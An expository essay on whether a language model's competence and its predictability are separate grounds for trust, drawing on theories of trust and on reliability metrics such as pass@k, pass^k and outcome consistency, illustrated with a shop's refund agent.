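# Competence and predictability as separate grounds for trusting language models

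## What competence, predictability and trust mean for a language model

Two reasons for trusting a person or a machine are competence, which means doing the task well, and predictability, which means that others can foresee what it will do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have one without the other. Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the shop's policy plainly entitles the customer to a refund. As a test, the shop's engineers give the model the same message five times, with the same order record and policy. The model approves the refund three times and refuses it twice.

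Over a year, the shop's model may still decide more requests correctly than the staff who used to handle them. Does that skill give the shop or the customer a reason to rely on it when neither can predict its next answer? The question seldom comes up in this form with human clerks, because most people expect a skilled clerk to decide the same case the same way from one day to the next.

### The terms

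Competence, also called capability, is how well a system can do a task. Evaluators usually measure it as an average success rate, so a model that decides 950 of 1,000 refund requests correctly has a success rate of 95%. This average doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two systems can be equally accurate even though one fails on particular tasks and the other fails at random. The refund model could score 95% while mishandling every request that involves a gift card, or while occasionally mishandling requests of any kind. A manager who knows about the gift card errors can send those requests to a person, but if the errors are random, the manager can't tell in advance which requests to send.

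Consistency means getting the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions. What counts as the same result depends on the use. For a shop's accounts, two replies that approve a refund in different words are consistent, but an approval and a refusal are not. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, similarly distinguishes differences in surface form from differences in action.

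Predictability is how well a given person, with the information they have, can foresee what a system will do and where it will fail, so it varies from person to person. If the model approves the kettle request 60% of the time, and the runs are independent, a manager can forecast between 570 and 630 approvals in 1,000 such requests and be right about 95% of the time. The customer, who has only one kettle, can foresee very little. Consistency does not guarantee predictability, because a model that consistently refuses gift-card refunds will still surprise a shop that has never tested such a request.

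Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one thinks of the system. A manager who dislikes the model but pays out whatever it approves, having no other way to clear the queue, still relies on it. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do what matters. A customer who drops a complaint to the bank because the model has promised a refund trusts the model, and will lose the price of the kettle if the refund never comes. Academic models of trust develop this definition in different ways.

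Reliance is warranted when there are good reasons for it, not merely when it turns out well. For example, two shops might let the same model pay refunds without review. One first compared the model's decisions on 2,000 old requests with those of its senior staff, while the other chose the model because it liked the sales demonstration. Both may have a good first month, but only the first shop's reliance was warranted.

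### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of roughly 3.5 English characters per token for its model Claude. Before each token, the model converts the text so far (the shop's instructions, the conversation, the order record and any of the reply already written) into a list of numbers. From that list it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and another piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

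The decoder usually picks by a weighted lottery, which engineers call sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how far the lottery favors the leading tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a support system that handles a refund dispute. To keep the arithmetic small they allow it only four next steps, each treated as one token: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case to a person (1.35), asking a clarifying question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, exp(2.5) is about 12.2 and the four exponentials add up to about 19.1, so the lookup gets 12.2/19.1, or 64%. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently:

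| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the decoder picks the highest-scored step in a little over three runs out of five, similar to the approval rate in the kettle test. The model computes the same scores each time and the decoder samples from them as its designers intended, so the variation is not a malfunction.

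A single changed token can have large effects, because every later token depends on the ones before it. In ordinary chat, the change may only affect the wording. But many businesses use agents, which are systems that let a model take actions such as searching a database or issuing a payment. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a few tokens can change a query for customers whose status is "active" into one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The database then returns different records, the agent continues from them, and two runs that began identically may end in different decisions.

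A language model's random draws come from a deterministic program called a pseudo-random number generator. Anyone who starts it from the same number, the seed, gets the same draws again. An engineer who controls the seed, the model, the input and the hardware can therefore replay a run exactly. Customers control none of these, and even business users control only some. For example, the model provider Cohere lets its users fix the seed but warns in its documentation that updates to the model may invalidate it.

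### Why variation remains without sampling

An obvious remedy is to set the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so software generally treats zero as a special case and always takes the highest-scored token. Some services are removing this option. According to Pozo Ramos's *temperature* (2026), a reference entry on the programming site Real Python, Anthropic rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error.

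Where users can set the temperature to zero, the output may still change from run to run, because computers keep a limited number of digits and so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects users. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, so the scores for one customer's request shift slightly with how busy the server is. Most of these shifts don't change the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a shift can put the other one on top, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

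He demonstrated the effect by giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After He replaced the routines whose order of addition varied with batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The replacement routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. Providers could remove this source of variation if they accepted slower service. As of November 2026 it persists in practice, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people routinely run software tests and benchmark evaluations as if it did not exist.

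Changes in wording would affect even a perfectly repeatable system, because different words give the model different numbers to compute from, and so different scores, even when a human reader sees no difference in meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Changes in format can have the same effect, for instance when a database starts writing its dates differently or returns its columns in a new order.

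The model's answer also depends on earlier context. Two customers who type the same sentence about a kettle rarely give the model the same input, because one of them may have complained about a late delivery ten minutes before, or the system may have retrieved a different page of the refund policy. Different answers to these inputs are not, strictly speaking, inconsistent. But customers cannot see the rest of the input, so the answers look inconsistent to them and are no easier to predict.

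Finally, the model may change while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of the underlying model. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined offer names tied to a particular version, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. Some changes are not announced at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial access points hourly for over four months and detected 37 suspected unannounced changes.

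Companies also change the software and instructions around a model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an instruction it added on April 16 to make its programming tool, Claude Code, less wordy had hurt the quality of the code when combined with other changes to the instructions. The company withdrew it four days later. It was one of several changes that spring, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It is harder still for a user who gets a poor answer to know whether it was due to chance or to a change in the system.

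### Four things a user may fail to foresee

To call a model unpredictable can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The user may be unable to foresee the next run because the system is inconsistent, as in the kettle case. Fixed seeds, fixed versions and repeatable servers all help, and the shop could also store the first decision and reuse it. None of these steps makes the decision right, since a system fixed on one of the two refusals would refuse the kettle every time.

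A user may also not know how rewording a request will affect the result. A model is robust to rewording if its success rate stays the same when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. A model that gives the same answer on every run can still lack this robustness if, for example, it always approves "my kettle came broken" but always refuses "the kettle was damaged on arrival". Even if the success rate stays the same, rewording can change the result for an individual customer, because new failures on some requests can offset new successes on others.

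Predictability also depends on knowing which tasks the model fails. If it always mishandles gift cards, anyone who has studied enough of its past decisions can foresee those failures. People without those records cannot, and may assume that a model that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones. Even a shop that has carefully recorded its model's weak points knows them for only one version, and an unannounced update may change them.

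The last gap concerns whether the model's stated confidence shows when it is failing. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for this property, which they split into calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. Suppose one model attaches 90% confidence to every refund decision and is right on 90 out of 100. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the shop find the ten mistakes. Another model attaches 70% confidence to all its correct decisions and 60% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, since the decisions at 70% are always right and those at 60% never are, but the shop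 could accept every decision above 65% and send the rest to its staff.

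## How theories of trust join and separate the two grounds

Researchers built the best-known theories of trust by studying managers and their staff, couples, and the operators of autopilots and factory controls. Most of these theories count skill as a reason to trust. They agree much less about predictability, which some authors treat as part of competence, others as part of good character, and a few as a separate ground. The difference matters little for a clerk who is both skilled and steady, but if a theory joins the two grounds, it is unclear how to judge a system that has only one. The shop's refund model, for example, may decide most requests correctly and still approves the same kettle claim only three times in five.

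### Skill and steadiness under one heading

Research on automation joins the two grounds most plainly. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust from several disciplines and applied it to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Almost every later study in the field has adopted this definition, according to Jieun Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

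"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" sorts the information that supports trust into three categories. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A pilot, for example, might know how well an autopilot has held altitude (performance), what control rules it follows (process), and that its makers designed it for cruising (purpose).

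Lee and See group reliability, predictability and ability under performance. They then describe performance as competence, shown by success in achieving the operator's goals, so they no longer distinguish predictability from skill. They join the two again when they summarize Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's theory of close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. There they call predictability "similar to ability" without arguing for the similarity.

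Their review of 14 earlier works shows how unsettled the sorting is. Among these works are a book by the sociologist Bernard Barber and studies by Jennings, by Butler and Cantrell, and by Mishra, who combined a literature review with interviews of 33 managers. Lee and See assign each basis of trust in these works to one of their three headings. A selection of the entries that concern skill or steadiness shows the pattern:

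| Earlier work | Basis of trust | Lee and See's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Barber (1983) | Competence | Performance |
| Barber (1983) | Persistence | Process |
| Butler and Cantrell (1984) | Competence | Performance |
| Butler and Cantrell (1984) | Consistency | Process |
| Jennings (1967) | Predictability | Process |
| Mishra (1996) | Competency | Performance |
| Mishra (1996) | Reliability | Performance |
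| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) | Reliability | Performance |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) | Dependability | Process |

Lee and See's review puts predictability under performance in its text but under process in its table. The table also puts consistency under process and reliability under performance. It labels the first stage in Rempel, Holmes and Zanna "reliability", though the text calls that stage "predictability". Some of these differences may reflect the original authors' usage, since they did not all mean the same thing by these words. But Lee and See offer no rule for deciding whether a predictable machine earns trust for what it does or for how it works.

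Joining the two grounds also affects their account of well-placed trust. They draw a graph with trust on one axis and the machine's capability, which they also label "trustworthiness", on the other. Trust that exceeds capability leads people to misuse the machine, and trust that falls short leads them to leave a useful machine idle. On this graph, a refund model that mishandles every gift card occupies the same point as one that makes the same number of errors at random, although the manager can plan around only the gift-card errors.

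Two refinements in the review help with part of this problem. Trust has functional specificity when it varies across a machine's functions, so a manager might trust the model with ordinary refunds but not with gift cards. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's capability from moment to moment, for instance when the context changes. Both depend on a visible difference between the cases the model handles well and those it handles badly. When identical requests on the same afternoon get different answers, the manager can't use function or context to tell which answers to trust.

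Muir's model of trust in machines, set out in papers from 1987 and 1994, seems at first to keep competence and predictability separate. The model is a grid whose rows are three things that, in Barber's account, people expect of one another. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. The second is technically competent performance of a role, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. The third is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that others will put one's interests before their own where duty requires it. The columns are predictability, dependability and faith.

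Muir's grid has a row for technical competence and a column for predictability, so its layout could describe a machine that is good at its task but hard to predict. Muir's entries don't describe such a machine. In Jieun Lee's reproduction of the grid, the competence entry under predictability is that the other party's behavior is predictable, and the next two are that the other party has a dependable nature and will continue to be dependable. None of the three mentions doing the task well. By predictability, Muir meant only the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation, so a pump that always delivered half the flow its operator asked for would satisfy the first entry.

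### Steadiness as part of character

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and named three features of that party that support it. Ability is the skills that give the party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. The three are related, but each can be high while another is low.

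Ability is specific to a domain because skill in one kind of work is weak evidence of skill in another. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" gives the example of colleagues who trust an employee with technical analysis but would not let them make the first contact with an important customer. Likewise, a language model's success at hard mathematics does not show that it is fit to handle refunds.

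Mayer and colleagues leave predictability out of their three features because being able to predict what others will do is not enough for trust, since what one predicts may be harmful. Earlier writers had often treated predictability and trust as nearly the same thing. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger" when someone delivers bad news. Employees can predict this reaction, but that gives them no reason to risk reporting a problem and may well stop them from doing so.

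They suggest that predictability has more to do with cooperation, which need not involve vulnerability. People may cooperate with someone they distrust if a strict manager or a contract makes that person behave, and the good behavior may end when the control does. Similarly, if the shop stores the refund model's first decision on each claim and reuses it, customers will see steady answers, but the steadiness comes from the shop's database and would vanish if an engineer removed it. The steadiness isn't evidence of how the model would decide the claim afresh.

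Mishra listed competence and reliability as separate dimensions of trust, but neither of two later schemes keeps reliability as its own dimension. Mayer and colleagues treat it as evidence of integrity, because people judge integrity partly by whether someone's past actions have been consistent and whether their deeds match their words. An unreliable person would therefore seem to lack principle. Lee and See put reliability under performance, next to competence.

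In a later meta-analysis, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) combined 132 independent samples to test how the features in Mayer and colleagues' model relate to trust, risk taking and job performance. They describe ability as the "can-do" part of trustworthiness, the skill to act well, and character as the "will-do" part, the choice to use that skill. They too count predictability as part of character, along with honesty and fairness, following Gabarro's three-year interview study of newly appointed managers. They also argue that a fair or moral person is predictable over the long term, which helps others cope with uncertainty.

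Treating predictability as a result of good character is plausible for people, since someone who keeps promises is easier to plan around, but a thermostat is predictable without having any character. This treatment also limits what the meta-analysis can show. Colquitt and colleagues tested ability, benevolence and integrity as separate influences on trust, with no separate term for predictability, so we can't tell from their results how much predictability adds once people have judged someone's skill and honesty.

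Counting definitions does not settle where steadiness belongs either. In *The Meanings of Trust*, McKnight and Chervany (1996) found that 30 of the 60 books and articles they collected defined trust through an attribute of the trusted party. They sorted these attributes into 16 groups. Benevolence was the most common, with 14 entries, and competence had ten. They consider this variety natural because different situations call for different attributes. A patient mainly needs a doctor to be competent, whereas a child depends more on a parent's benevolence. The doctor's motives start to matter when one of several possible treatments pays the doctor better.

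The doctor example assumes that a competent doctor is also consistent. The patient needs the right diagnosis for this illness on this visit. A high average accuracy over all patients secures that only if the doctor performs reliably from one patient to the next. McKnight and Chervany do not mention this assumption, presumably because nobody expects a good doctor to give two different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same morning.

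### The able but erratic party

Mayer and colleagues discuss at some length people who are predictable but not trusted, such as a superior who consistently punishes people who bring bad news, or a person who is consistently selfish. They say much less about someone who is able and well-meaning but erratic. Their closest remark is that a lack of consistency would make people question the other party's values.

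The imbalance is understandable because they were arguing against writers who nearly equated trust with predictability, and one example of a predictable but untrustworthy boss was enough to rebut that view. The example shows that predictability is not sufficient for trust, but it does not show whether predictability is necessary.

Although their list of features that make someone trustworthy omits predictability, their definition of trust seems to require a minimum of it. They define trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other party to perform a particular action, and expecting an action means predicting it. They do not specify how confident the prediction has to be. A customer who knows that the model approves 60% of claims like hers has only a weak expectation of a refund, however well the model performs on average across all claims.

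It makes sense to doubt the values of some people who behave erratically. A manager who enforces a rule against one employee and waives it for another invites suspicion of favoritism. Values don't explain the refund model's inconsistency, because its approvals and refusals come from the same scores and a weighted lottery, and no values changed between runs. Customers may still react as if values were involved. Mayer and colleagues hold that perceived integrity matters for trust whatever caused the perception. A customer who learns that a neighbor got a refund for an identical kettle may well conclude that the shop is unfair. The customer would be at least partly right, since a system that follows a clear policy in only three runs out of five is not adhering to it.

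The division into "can-do" and "will-do" has a similar gap. It covers a colleague who lacks the skill and one who has it but chooses not to use it. The refund model fits neither case, because its approvals show that it has the skill, and it has no motive for withholding that skill on the runs that go wrong. Both theories were made for parties that act by choice. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, so whether a language model falls under it depends on how the user sees the model.

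Predictable bad behavior can lower trust while making it easier to decide when to rely on someone. Suppose one superior always punishes employees who report bad news. Another usually deals with problems better than anyone else in the firm but, on one day in five and for no visible reason, punishes whoever comes through the door. Employees may be equally reluctant to report bad news to both. But the first superior's staff know what to avoid and can safely discuss everything else, while the second's staff face the same risk on every visit.

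### Why joining them was reasonable

Theories of trust that put competence and predictability under one heading lose little by it, because the same observations support both. Nobody observes competence directly, so a shop hiring a clerk can look only at what the clerk has done. If the clerk got 950 of 1,000 past decisions right and hasn't changed much since, that record is evidence of skill. Under the same condition, it also supports a forecast that about 95 of the next 100 decisions will be correct.

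The argument is even stronger for conventional machines. A controller that follows fixed rules gives the same output for the same input until a part wears out or someone changes the program, so an engineer who has tested a case once knows what the controller will do when that case recurs. Its mistakes also tend to repeat, so the engineer can reproduce them, find the cause and warn the operators. Learning how well such a machine works is therefore largely the same as learning what it will do.

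Even a skilled clerk has bad days, but skill in a person usually brings steadiness. A clerk who understood the refund policy well enough to decide a claim correctly on Monday still understands it on Tuesday. The clerk may also remember Monday's claim and check the new one against it, and knows that a manager could ask why two identical claims had different outcomes. A language model that receives each claim separately has no record of the earlier one unless the surrounding software supplies it, and it won't have to explain different outcomes to a manager.

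Lee and See describe a form of reasoning that makes the two grounds seem even more closely linked. People who watch a system perform infer how it works, and they use that idea to predict how it will perform. A manager who sees a clerk make correct decisions infers that the clerk understands the policy, and so expects correct decisions on claims the clerk has never seen. The record then seems to be evidence of more than the clerk's average accuracy.

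This reasoning fails for a sampled model when the manager infers that the model has a settled way of deciding. A correct answer shows that the model can produce that answer, but another run may produce a different one. An engineer who knows how sampling works can correct the inference, but she still cannot tell which answer the next customer will get.

### The assumption about stability

All of these reasons assume that behavior is stable, and some of the older theories come close to stating this assumption. Barber's most general expectation is that the natural and social order will persist, and expectations about a particular person's competence presuppose a similar stability. In Jieun Lee's summary, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna based predictability on the consistency of a partner's repeated behavior and the stability of the social environment. Lee and See observe that trust matters less in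 stable, well-structured organizations, where procedures settle much of what people do, and more where a system is too complex to understand completely. Outsiders also find it hardest to check whether complex systems are stable, so the case for joining competence and predictability is least secure where people most need trust.

"Stability" covers several conditions, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others. A shop can forecast a model's overall success rate from its record only if the model and the mix of requests stay roughly the same. It can check for changes in the model by running the same set of old requests every month. If the success rate on that set moves by more than chance would explain, the old record is no longer a good guide, perhaps because the provider has updated the model. The success rate on live requests can also fall while the rate on the fixed set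 holds steady, for example in January, when customers return kinds of gifts that the record hardly covers.

Predicting a single decision requires a stable rate, and it also requires that requests alike in every relevant respect get the same decision, which can be tested by running the same requests again. Suppose the model decides 95% of the fixed set correctly on both Monday and Tuesday but fails on different requests each day. Its competence has not changed, yet Monday's list of failures would not have helped anyone predict Tuesday's. The five runs of the kettle claim show that the decision varies for one request, but only repeated runs of many requests could show how common such variation is. If nearly all the failures fell on the same requests every time, this part of the case for joining the two grounds would still hold.

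A record must also be informative about tasks that are not in it. People who can do a difficult job can usually do easier jobs of the same kind, so others can guess what they are good at from a few examples. Mayer and colleagues' rule that ability is specific to a domain works well for people because the domains are familiar. Everyone knows, for example, that analyzing data and charming a customer are different talents. But a model may do well at one task and badly at another that no one would think to distinguish from it, such as refunds to a bank card and refunds to a gift card. Errors on easy requests would suggest this problem if the model handles harder requests of the same general kind. Repeating the requests already in the record will not reveal it, however steady the results.

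## How far success rate and consistency can vary independently

Two agents can have the same success rate but differ greatly in consistency. Suppose agents A and B attempt a large set of tasks many times, and both succeed in 60% of attempts. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, regardless of earlier results.

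A test that ran every task once would score both agents at about 60%, so its results would not distinguish them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a pass that holds only one time in five "luck recorded as competence". Of the two agents, only B owes its passes partly to luck.

### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers first used repeated attempts to measure how well models write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k, a measure they credit to Kulal and colleagues. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming because automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works.

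*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Because a customer gets only one decision rather than the best of several, the paper introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Each task allows only one correct final state of the company's database, so an agent may word its replies differently each time and still pass.

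If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, and its attempts are independent, then pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For agent A, p is 1 on 60% of the tasks and 0 on the others, so both measures are 0.60 for every k. For agent B, p is 0.6 on every task, so pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99.

Agent B looks far better than agent A by one measure and far worse by the other. At a given success rate, pass@k goes up as an agent becomes more erratic, so it is a poor guide to consistency. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists pass@k as a common measure of consistency and pass^k only as a stricter alternative.

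Both measures also depend on skill, since an agent that fails everything scores zero on each. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for steadiness alone, which they call outcome consistency. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of an agent's results on a task is p(1 − p). That is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the actual variance to this maximum:

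1 − p(1 − p)/(1/4) = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The same number is the chance that two runs of a task agree minus the chance that they disagree. Two runs of agent B agree 52% of the time and disagree 48% of the time, so its outcome consistency is 0.04. Agent A's is 1.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
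| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

In a February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues got this formula wrong by dividing each task's variance by p(1 − p) instead of by 1/4. Because p(1 − p) is itself the variance, every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the agent had passed it four times out of five or only twice. In a later version, they thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

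A model that fails every time also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, even if its wrong answers differ. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Its outcome consistency on that question would be perfect because all ten answers were wrong.

### The limits

How far apart can two agents with the same success rate be? Let a be the success rate averaged over all tasks. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to 2p − 1, this gives

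outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the success chances from task to task. It is zero when every task has the same chance, as with agent B, and outcome consistency is then (2a − 1)². It is largest when every chance is either 0 or 1, as with agent A. Var(p) is then a(1 − a), and outcome consistency is exactly 1. Every other agent with success rate a lies between these limits.

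This result follows from an identity in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). The total variance of a model's scores is the variance from differences between questions plus the variance from different answers to the same question. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the total is a(1 − a), where a is the success rate, so the success rate determines the total but not how it divides between the two sources. Agents A and B both have a total variance of 0.24, but all of A's comes from differences between tasks and all of B's from differences between runs of the same task.

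If an agent's average success rate across tasks is a, then its pass^k, the average chance that it succeeds at a task in all k attempts, must lie between aᵏ and a. It cannot exceed a, because a task with success chance p has a chance pᵏ of k successes, and pᵏ is never larger than p. It cannot fall below aᵏ, because averaging the kth powers of unequal numbers gives more than the kth power of their average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves this lower limit and shows that, when k is 2 or more, an agent reaches it only if all its tasks have the same success chance. In the paper's example, a financial company ships a refund agent after measuring a success rate of 72%. With that success rate, the agent's pass^5 could be anything from 19% to 72%.

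| Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.078 to 0.60 | almost 0 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.59 to 0.90 | almost 0 to 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.951 to 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.99 |

We can infer almost nothing about an agent's consistency from a success rate of 60%. At 99%, consistency can vary only a little, because an agent that rarely fails has few chances to get different outcomes on the same task. Consistency is similarly constrained at very low success rates. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96.

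Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability will make models reliable on its own only in the limit of perfect accuracy, so they reject the objection that a separate measure is unnecessary. The last column of the table supports this by showing how close to perfect an agent must be when a job involves many repetitions. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 repetitions without a failure. For a 99% chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.99%.

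Real agents fall between A and B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), one coding agent had a success rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. At that success rate, its pass^5 could have been anywhere from 10% to 63.5%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a model ran 32 scenarios five times each and got mixed results on 16 of them.

### A measure whose range does not shrink

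The narrowing near perfect accuracy is partly due to the measure. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which medical researchers and psychologists use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It is the share of the total variance due to differences between tasks, or Var(p)/[a(1 − a)] when results are either right or wrong. The coefficient is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, and it can take any value between 0 and 1 at every success rate except 0% and 100%. To show why accuracy is not enough, the paper compares two agents that are both 73% accurate but have coefficients of 0.66 and 0.30. Their outcome consistencies would be about 0.73 and 0.45.

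An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, the same as agent B's, although two of its runs agree 98% of the time. Near-perfect skill therefore guarantees consistent outcomes but not a high intraclass correlation. A shop that worries about treating identical claims differently should look at outcome consistency. If it wants to find the remaining 1% of failures and send those requests to a person, it should look at the intraclass correlation instead.

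Mustahsan and colleagues warn that the coefficient can be low either because the agent is erratic or because the tasks are too similar in difficulty. An agent's coefficient on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its coefficient on a more varied set.

### Why a few runs make an erratic agent look steady

Testers can't observe p directly, so they run each task K times and use the observed success rate instead. This makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. With only one run per task, every agent looks perfectly consistent because there is no second result to compare.

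With five runs, agent B's results on a task can divide in three ways:

| Split of five runs | Chance for agent B | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 0.36 |
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 0.04 |

The average, weighted by these chances, is 0.23, nearly six times the true value of 0.04. Five runs cannot split more evenly than three to two, so no task can score below 0.04 and chance can only raise agent B's score.

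Measured consistency is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. Running each task more times reduces this bias, and with 50 runs per task agent B would average about 0.06. Adding tasks doesn't help, because each new task brings the same bias. A tester can also correct the average afterwards with the standard unbiased estimate of variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of K. With five runs, the correction increases a score's distance from 1 by a quarter, so a measured 0.80 becomes 0.75. Agent A needs no correction, since its results on a task never vary. The bias therefore makes the gap between steady and erratic agents look too small, especially for agents that succeed about half the time on many tasks.

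Estimates of pass^k have a related problem. Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives a biased answer, and the same is true of pass^k. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, so that its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. If testers run the task ten times and raise the observed rate to the eighth power, their answers will average 29%. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. From n runs with c successes, they take all the ways of choosing k runs and find the share in which every chosen run succeeded:

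pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

This estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support that conclusion, since nine successes would have given an estimate of 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Averaging over many tasks tends to cancel out these errors.

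Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, testers get the most precise success rate by spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over ten. At the extreme, however, testers run each task only once, so they can't measure consistency, and agents A and B look the same. For their own measure, Mustahsan and colleagues found that 8 to 16 runs per task were enough on structured tasks, but that complex reasoning took at least 32.

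### Steady but surprising, erratic but foreseeable

Agent A's consistency doesn't help someone who knows only its success rate and gives it a single task. They have a 60% chance of getting a correct result with either agent. Wang makes a similar point about two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model would repeat its answers exactly, the scores don't show which is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

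Once the user has a record of past results, agent A is easier to predict than agent B. If agent A has solved a task once, it will solve it again, whereas agent B still has a 60% chance. A complete record would remove all uncertainty about agent A's next result on a familiar task, but none about agent B's. Consistency therefore limits how well anyone could predict a single result, and the user's knowledge determines how close they come to that limit. On unfamiliar tasks, even a complete record of agent A's failures helps only if those failures share something the user can recognize.

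Either agent's total over 1,000 fresh tasks drawn at random can be forecast as 600 give or take 30, the same as for the 1,000 kettle requests. If the same 1,000 tasks come back the next day, agent A will repeat its total exactly, while agent B's will vary by about the same margin as before. Agent B is predictable enough for someone who only needs the total to within a few percent.

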